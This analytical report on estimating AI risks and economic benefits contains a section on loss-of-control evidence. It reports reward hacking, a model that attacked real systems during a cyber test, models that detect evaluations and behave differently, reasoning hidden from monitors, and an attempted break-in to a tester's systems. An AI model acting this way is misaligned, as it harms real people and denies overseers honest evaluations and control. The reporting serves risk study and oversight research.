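Carpenter and colleagues use the model to calculate how much risk an analyst misses by looking only at the past. If the analyst would notice a share π of the imagined risk anyway, the amount missed is (1 − π) × λ × ξ. With π at 25%, the analyst misses $1.5 billion of the $2 billion. Writing scenarios helps most early on, before casual discussion has made the same dangers widely known.

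The weak point is λ. The terrorism exercise asked insurers to estimate their losses but not the probability of the attack, so it is a precedent for only the easier half of the job. A car bomb at a particular corner on a particular morning has practically no chance of happening, so λ is meaningful only if it covers a range of similar attacks, and someone must decide how similar they have to be. Underwriters also have no real event to check their guesses against. The model allows for errors in their loss estimates but assumes that these average out to zero. If the underwriters all err in the same direction, perhaps because they have read the same alarming report, writing more scenarios won't correct the error.

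Scenarios will also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that practised scenario writers may become overconfident about these. Still, scenarios have an advantage over surveys because they show where people disagree. Two underwriters whose estimates for the subway attack differ tenfold can find out whether they disagree about access to a laboratory, the number of would-be attackers or the chance that police would intervene. This detail can also calm exaggerated fears, because a scenario that needs eight unlikely steps looks less likely once someone has written them all out.

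### The evidence for loss of control

For loss of control, experts also disagree about the second step, whether AI systems have the necessary abilities and tendencies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could let an AI system escape human control. Three of the reviewers separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

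Uuk and colleagues rated six properties "weakly plausible": acting independently, persuasion, strategic deception, resisting shutdown, learning the wrong goal in training, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They rated a model's ability to copy itself without help "speculative", because the only two studies had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". Overall, they call loss of control weakly plausible, which describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the event is improbable.

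The study of reward hacking by Denison and colleagues (2024) shows why the ratings are so cautious. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward. This happened in under 1% of trials, but further training to remove the behaviour didn't eliminate it. The experiment showed that models can do this, but it couldn't show whether they would without earlier training on tasks they could cheat on.

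The three raters all have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, and they favoured well-known studies, which tend to have striking results. Both are reasons to expect a more alarming verdict, so the moderate one is more credible. But the verdict depends on how strict the raters are. By their own analysis, a stricter reading would leave only strategic deception at "weakly plausible" and lower five of the other properties to "speculative", while a more generous one would raise deception and independent action to "highly plausible".

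None of the studies received the top rating for whether its results hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would risk letting it escape. If so, the evidence dilemma is most severe for loss of control, since a government that waits for strong evidence before acting may not get it in time.

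The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and an accident has since provided more realistic evidence than a laboratory study can. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These included an attempted supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. However, the developer's usual cyber safeguards were off, and exceeding a task is far from an irreversible loss of control.

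*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

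### Tests that models recognise

The rating for situational awareness is now the most outdated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, describes several changes that make oversight harder. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the runs of one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

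An invented example shows why this matters for estimates of risk. Suppose that one model in ten would behave dangerously in real use, and that a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model can't recognise the test, it passes only 20% of the time. The probability that a model which passes is dangerous is then:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

A pass lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well enough to pass 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 9.5%, and the testers learn almost nothing from a pass.

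A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

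*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its score, and giving it a wrong purpose lowered the score. This may explain the Fable result, since peralice's line also revealed what the benchmark measured. Testers also can't correct for the gap by assuming that every model is worse than it looks, because the error can go either way, depending on what the model takes the test to be about.

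Developers could measure the error for each new model, but they don't always publish it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety document that Anthropic released with Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, which is information a risk estimate needs.

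Capability tests can also mislead, because a model that deliberately underperforms looks less capable than it is, and one that cheats may look more capable. AISI built a detector for cheating in its own tests and improved it several times, but still treats its counts of cheating as minimums. In one test that a setup error had made impossible, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems.

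Reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works is one way to check a suspicious result, but it is becoming less reliable too. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

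Testers are changing their methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real, because Mythos 5 reasoned that way about real people. For now, a clean test result should lower a risk estimate by less than it would have a year or two ago, and the estimate will depend more on judgment.

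## From time saved on tasks to growth in the economy

Economists estimate AI's benefits much as analysts estimate its risks. They break the question into steps, measure the easy ones and use judgment for the rest. The easiest step is measuring how much time AI saves a worker on a particular task. Estimating the growth of a whole economy from that takes several more numbers, and forecasters choose them so differently that their results range from less than 1% extra output after ten years to a tenfold increase.

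### The task-based calculation

The best-known cautious forecast comes from an economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a complaint. He estimates what share of the tasks AI can affect, what share of those are worth automating, and how much AI cuts their cost. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting, then gives the effect on total factor productivity:

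TFP gain = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10%. The economy can now produce everything it produced before with 0.2% fewer workers and machines. If the freed workers and machines make something else, output rises by 0.2%.

For AI, Acemoglu started from an estimate that about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, are "exposed", which roughly means that a language model could halve the time they take. He combined it with an estimate that automation would pay for itself in 23% of exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. For the cost saving, he averaged the results of two experiments and got 27% of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving is about 14.4% of their total cost. The result is:

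0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He lowers the ten-year figure to under 0.53% to allow for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context. An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71%, and the United Nations panel still cites that number.

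The table below shows the formula's results with different inputs. Only the top row is Acemoglu's. Each later row changes one input to an invented value and keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Exposed share of GDP | Share worth automating | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| AI gets cheaper to install | 20% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
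| AI can do more kinds of task | 50% | 80% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| AI saves more on each task | 50% | 80% | 30% | 12% | 1.1% |

The bottom row is 18 times the top one because several inputs rose together, though none by more than a factor of four. Published forecasts differ for the same reason. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect AI to add 0.5–1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, depending on how many tasks they assume firms can profitably automate. Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD estimate 0.25–0.6 points. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5%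 by 2035.

The 23% figure for the share of tasks worth automating is probably the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. A bakery that wanted a camera to check its ingredients had to pay for a system built and trained for that purpose, whereas it can get help with its emails from a language model for a few dollars a month. The share is therefore likely to be much higher for language models, though the time people spend checking the output reduces the savings.

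*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that the calculation is presented as covering AI's whole economic effect but leaves out the most important channels. The formula counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, not new products or faster research, which could keep raising growth long after firms had automated everything worth automating. The objection is sound, so 0.66% is not a ceiling. However, no trials show how much AI speeds up an economy's research, so a forecaster who includes that channel has to rely even more on judgment.

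Hulten's theorem also works only for fairly small changes. If AI did half of all tasks at almost no cost, the other half would limit output. Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and workers move to the tasks AI can't do. The same workers could then do twice as much of each remaining task, so output would double. In general, if AI does a share s of the work for free, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). Output would be five times as high if AI did 80% of the work, and ten times as high if it did 90%. AI could achieve the same increases with a smaller share if people can replace the remaining tasks with things it produces.

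### Trials with workers

The two experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% covered customer support and writing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats and raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 14%. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing.

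Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and reports, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. These are large effects, but the tasks took under half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular employer or client.

Software shows how much that kind of knowledge can matter. In an early trial by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a small web server from scratch as a standard exercise, and those with an AI assistant finished 56% faster than those without. A 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, instead studied developers working on their own projects. Its abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 developers and 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for five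 years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. The model lacked much of their knowledge of the code, and checking and correcting its suggestions took time.

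The slowdown finding now applies mainly to the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported the results of a larger experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on the time taken.

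METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and lower pay may have deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they would have hated to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain. So the developers could tell to some extent where AI would help, and the tasks they kept out of the trial probably had larger gains. But 12% is far below the gain most developers report.

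When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR (2026) expects speed to overstate value because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of three days, but she would never have built it without AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a similar warning about time saved on AI-written code, some of which nobody would have paid a person to write.

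Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and keen users of AI were presumably more likely to respond.

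Records of actual work don't rely on people's memory, but they still don't show how much the work was worth. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a rough upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The evidence as a whole suggests that AI now speeds up most programmers, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much.

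### From the worker to the national accounts

Even a large gain on a task can be a small gain for a firm. Suppose that AI triples a programmer's speed on work that fills a third of her week. That work now takes a ninth of a week and the rest still takes two thirds, so a week's work takes 78% of a week. Her output can rise by 29%, much less than the 200% gain in speed on the task. The firm may gain less if her code has to wait for a colleague who checks it at the old speed, and it gains nothing if she spends the saved time on longer breaks.

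Danish data are the best-known sign that time saved on tasks can fail to produce economic growth. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time on average. The effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an average change of more than 1%.

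The UN panel cites the Danish results as early evidence on AI's productivity effects. But pay and hours can stay the same while output improves, for example if workers use the spare time to write better reports. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not disrupted these jobs by 2024, but much weaker evidence that they had not made anyone more productive. It also predates most use of agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own.

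Another explanation for weak national figures is delay. Before AI can help much, a firm may have to clean up its data, retrain its staff and redesign how work passes between them. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the result as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips and later climbs above its starting point. The term comes from a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

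Part of the dip comes from how statisticians measure output. Imagine a firm whose 100 workers produce $10 million a year. It assigns ten of them to prepare its records and procedures for AI, and output falls to $9 million. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but official statistics mostly don't count them as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Two years later, all 100 workers are back at their usual jobs and produce $11.5 million a year. Productivity seems to have risen by 28% since the low point, although the firm is only 15% more productive than when it began.

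Electricity followed a similar path. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that early factories arranged their machinery around a large central engine, which drove it through belts. Electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but owners had to redesign the building to benefit, and the productivity gains took decades to arrive.

The J-curve is a plausible account, but it fits almost any disappointing result, because a technology that will never raise productivity much looks just like one at the bottom of the curve. A later rise in productivity would distinguish them, and some economists think it has begun. Ma (2026) writes in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy moved into the J-curve's "harvest phase". Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital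 Economics, who pointed out that output in information and communications technology had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot.

A single good year of productivity growth is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because output per hour also moves with the business cycle and with how much equipment firms install. A lasting change would be easier to interpret. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since. If AI restored the old rate for ten years, workers would produce about 7% more per hour at the end than on the current trend.

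### The range of forecasts

The UN panel gives a range of forecasts for the economic gains from AI. Acemoglu's is the lowest, with total factor productivity rising by less than 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates, including one by Goldman Sachs in 2023, have GDP 5–7% higher over the same period. The highest forecast is a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates everything and output rises about tenfold. In that scenario, wages fall sharply once AI can do about 80% of tasks, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

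The panel then cites a survey as an anchor, reporting a median forecast that AI will contribute roughly 1.2% a year to US TFP by 2030. This misreads the survey. Karger and colleagues asked for TFP growth from all causes, averaged over the five years to 2030. They compare the answer with a current rate of 0.97% and with the US Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 0.82% for 2025–2029. Even if AI accounts for the whole difference, its implied contribution to annual growth is only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, about a third or less of what the panel's wording suggests.

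The 1.2% is also the median answer of the economists in the survey. The AI experts gave the same figure, but the superforecasters and the general public said 1.0%, which is close to today's rate. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts but used answers from only 121, including 69 economists. These economists were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

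More recently, the managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade if businesses and workers adapt (Georgieva, October 2026). After ten years, that would add about 5% to the world economy, or $6 trillion a year based on its current size of roughly $120 trillion.

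The forecasts are easier to compare as yearly effects:

| Forecast | Published figure | Effect per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP 0.66% higher after ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 |
| Karger and colleagues (economists) | Total US TFP growth of 1.2% a year to 2030 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP growth 0.25–0.6 points higher | 0.25–0.6 |
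| Georgieva | World growth about 0.5 points higher | 0.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | World GDP 7% higher after ten years | 0.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth 0.5–1.3 points higher | 0.5–1.3 |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing. GDP usually rises somewhat more than TFP, since higher productivity makes further investment worthwhile, and AI may affect a rich country more than the world as a whole. But even excluding full automation, the forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 20. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year to US TFP growth. Most of these forecasters therefore expect AI to raise growth about as much as the spread of computers and the internet did, or less.

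### Forecasts that models have overtaken

Several of the lower forecasts are based on what older AI could do. The exposure estimate Acemoglu uses dates from 2023 and rests on judgments about models of GPT-4's generation. Aghion and Bunel's forecast and the Penn Wharton forecast draw on work by the same researchers. The cost savings were measured with even older tools: the support agents used an assistant built on a version of GPT-3, and the writers used an early ChatGPT. Neither tool could work alone for hours on a software project, as current models can. Acemoglu's figure is best read as the value of 2023's AI once firms have adopted it, not as a forecast for the AI they will have in 2030.

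In a survey by Karger and colleagues, run from October 2025 to February 2026, participants divided their probability among three scenarios for AI in 2030. Models have since reached part of what these scenarios describe. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. The economists gave this scenario a 39% chance and the superforecasters 45%.

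In late 2026, leading models already often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This roughly matches the doubling trend described earlier, which implies tasks of 8 to 20 hours by now. In software, the least progress that these forecasters expected by 2030 has more or less arrived four years early. Their "slow" scenario as a whole hasn't fully arrived, because it also includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes and requires every ability to be as cheap and reliable as a person's.

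The survey suggests that the economists' growth forecasts are not far too low. Participants also forecast growth on the assumption of "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On that assumption, the economists' median forecast rises from 1.2% to 2.0% for TFP growth and from 2.5% to 3.3% for GDP growth. So even if every economist became certain of rapid progress, the GDP growth forecast would rise by less than a percentage point. By 2050, that difference would make the US economy about 25% larger than in their main forecast.

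Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. The economists who expect modest growth pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to spread. They also said that shortages of power and chips could limit the use of AI, and that ageing populations and trade wars could offset some of the gains.

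The economists may be too cautious. The bottleneck formula above suggests that output would double if AI took over half of all tasks at negligible cost. Spread over 20 years, that doubling would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. The economists expect total growth of only 3.5% around 2050 even after rapid progress, so they must think that AI will do far less than it could, or that the remaining tasks will hold the economy back more than the formula allows. The history of technology supports their caution, but no previous technology could do most of the work of installing itself, and over a billion people began using conversational AI within a few years. The economists acknowledge the uncertainty, and their median range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%.

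### The investment boom

AI is already raising GDP in a way largely unrelated to these calculations. GDP includes the construction of a data centre in the year it happens, whether or not anyone later uses the building productively. Georgieva similarly distinguishes a boost to demand today from a possible boost to what the economy can supply in the future.

AI investment currently adds less to GDP than the amount spent, because some of the money goes on imports. If a US company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but imports rise by $70 million, so GDP rises by only $30 million. Rising share prices also lift demand because shareholders spend some of their gains, as Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute explains.

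The economic boost from building data centres ends when construction does, whereas a productivity gain lasts. Some of that boost also comes at the expense of other firms. Brainard (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* that AI's demand for capital raises borrowing costs and crowds out investment in other industries. Liberty Street Economics reports that AI demand has also pushed up the price of memory chips, and therefore of consumer electronics. The lost GDP is thus a poor measure of the cost of a rule that would slow data centre building, since some of the money and workers would go elsewhere.

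The investment depends on profits that mostly don't exist yet. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were set to spend about twice that in 2026. Most of the increase is for AI, though the totals include other spending. The paper argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. As a rough calculation, suppose the two years' spending, about $1,140 billion, buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10% return. The firms would then need about $340 billion a year to replace the equipment and provide that return, before paying for electricity or staff.

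Much of the money is now borrowed. Georgieva writes that the companies that run the largest data centres now issue 10% of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, up from under 1% two years ago. These companies also own stakes in AI developers, which buy computing power from them. If a developer's sales disappoint, its backer can lose money both as a shareholder and as a supplier.

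Georgieva describes several ways this could go wrong. AI developers might report disappointing revenue, and their share prices would fall. A serious incident with a frontier model, or a large cyberattack, might shake investors' confidence. In the severe case, falling prices would spread from one indebted company to the next, and then abroad, because investors around the world hold these assets. She attaches no probabilities or losses to these scenarios, so they can't go into an expected-loss calculation of the kind used for cyberattacks. But they still add to the case for safeguards, because a safeguard that prevents a major AI incident may also prevent a market crash that would hurt people who have never used AI.

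A crash would not show that AI is useless. Georgieva compares the boom to the building of the railways, and in Britain many railway investors of the 1840s lost heavily on lines that carried goods and passengers for generations. Investors in AI could lose money even if it raises productivity a lot. If developers compete hard enough, prices fall and most of the benefit goes to the people and firms that use AI, while the companies that borrowed to build the data centres may fail to repay their debts.

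## Benefits that output figures miss, and who receives them

GDP counts a service at its price, so a free chatbot adds little to it directly, however useful people find it. Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A student who would pay up to $30 for a month of ChatGPT has a surplus of $30 if she gets it free and $10 if she pays $20.

Nobody can look up the most that people would pay, so economists ask what they would accept to go without. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, which the researchers drew at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's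 access. In March 2026, with 1,908 usable responses, the average was $124.50. Multiplying by the number of users gives a yearly total:

$124.50 a month × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate of generative AI's value to users, $183 billion, based on a July 2026 survey of 2,000 people. That is up from $116 billion a year earlier and equals about 0.6% of US GDP. The average value per user has fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from new users.

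The average is far above what a typical user reported. In March, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. About 12% refused even $500, and they account for roughly $60 of the average (12% of $500). The researchers assumed these users valued AI at $500, though some would presumably hold out for more. But the offer was hypothetical, and $500 is easier to refuse when the money isn't real.

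The $183 billion surplus is what US users would lose if every AI tool disappeared, so it does not measure the cost of a filter or a delayed release. Adding it to AI's productivity gains would count some benefits twice, because almost half of the people in the March survey also use AI for work, and some of what they would miss is the time it saves them there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out side effects such as addiction and lost expertise.

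### Faster discovery

Acemoglu's calculation leaves out faster research, which can keep raising output because discoveries remain available to everyone and later discoveries build on them. Suppose a country's laboratories find 10 useful treatments a year and AI raises that to 12. After 10 years, patients have 20 more treatments than they would have had without AI, and the gap is still growing.

AI's benefit to research depends on whether it speeds up the steps that hold research back. If a new drug takes 12 years, and scientists spend one of them working out the shape of a protein, a tool that does this instantly would bring the drug to patients only 8% sooner.

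AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, comes close to being such a tool. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic code. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind and its partners have published over 200 million predictions for free, and according to the United Nations panel, over 3 million researchers use them.

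Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked for AlphaFold's effects in a database of 570,000 important proteins. Scientists already knew the structures of about 8% of them from experiments, so AlphaFold revealed little new about those. For the rest, it provided the first structures, and basic research on these newly predicted proteins rose by 15–40% relative to the others. Early-stage drug research on them did not noticeably increase in the first three years, but the drug data are noisy and omit experiments that companies keep private.

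Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) reported more favourable results in *AI in Science*. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, and researchers who built on it submitted 45–49% more experimental protein structures. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, kept control of the methods. The findings are associations, and the scientists who adopted AlphaFold may have been more productive anyway. Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed, which suggests that AlphaFold's effect on this output was smaller than the 45–49% figure implies.

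AlphaFold has clearly changed what biologists study, but most of any gain for patients is still to come. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists the steps that remain after a protein's structure is known, including testing a drug for toxicity, running clinical trials and obtaining approval.

Hurricane forecasts reach the public much faster. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September 2026 the model had also predicted that year's storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros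 (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

Cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, or about 14,000 a year. If an extra day of accurate warning prevented one death in 50, it would save 280 lives a year. That fraction is invented, because there seems to be no published estimate of the lives the model has saved. The true number depends on whether warnings reach people and whether those people have somewhere safe to go.

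Self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out, are further from any measured benefit to the public. The United Nations panel reports that they have made materials discovery more than ten times as fast, but a new material may be too expensive to manufacture or no better than the one already in use.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data behind a study that appeared to trace AI's effect from the laboratory to the product, or in the study's findings. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in late 2024 that scientists at a large US company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents with AI. Prominent economists, including Acemoglu, praised the paper. For about six months, the most striking number on AI in industrial research came from a single paper with data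 that outsiders could not check. An estimate that used the 44% needs a different source, because a more cautious version of the figure would still depend on the same data.

AlphaFold and the hurricane model are also not general-purpose AI, because each does one kind of task. Their benefits are a weak argument against a rule that delayed new frontier models, since both could keep running under it. General-purpose models do contribute to research in other ways. For example, the United Nations panel reports that AI may have cut the work of screening scientific literature by about 60% in some settings.

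### Health care and schooling

About one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, so general-purpose models already reach patients directly. Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. They tested an assistant that warned clinicians of possible mistakes during nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups, so even this study gives stronger evidence of better decisions than of better health.

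There are more trials in education, and their findings conflict on whether AI helps. The table gives effects in standard deviations of students' results. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | How students used AI | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, school mathematics | In pairs, during lessons that teachers planned around it | +0.26 |
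| Tennessee, remedial mathematics | As optional help during compulsory practice | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| University of Maryland, many subjects | As an optional chatbot that mostly gave direct answers | −0.29 to −0.37 |
| 19 universities, applied science and mathematics | Through tools that instructors designed for their own classes | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Google ran the trial of its own product but hired an outside organisation to write the tests. The gain equals more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, though the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below.

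In Tennessee, the AI tutor gave hints rather than answers, but students rarely asked for help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from the same practice website without AI. They cost roughly $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

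In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at Maryland to offer the university's chatbot or not. Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations in sections of the same course and by 0.29 across all courses, although the second figure is only weakly significant. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

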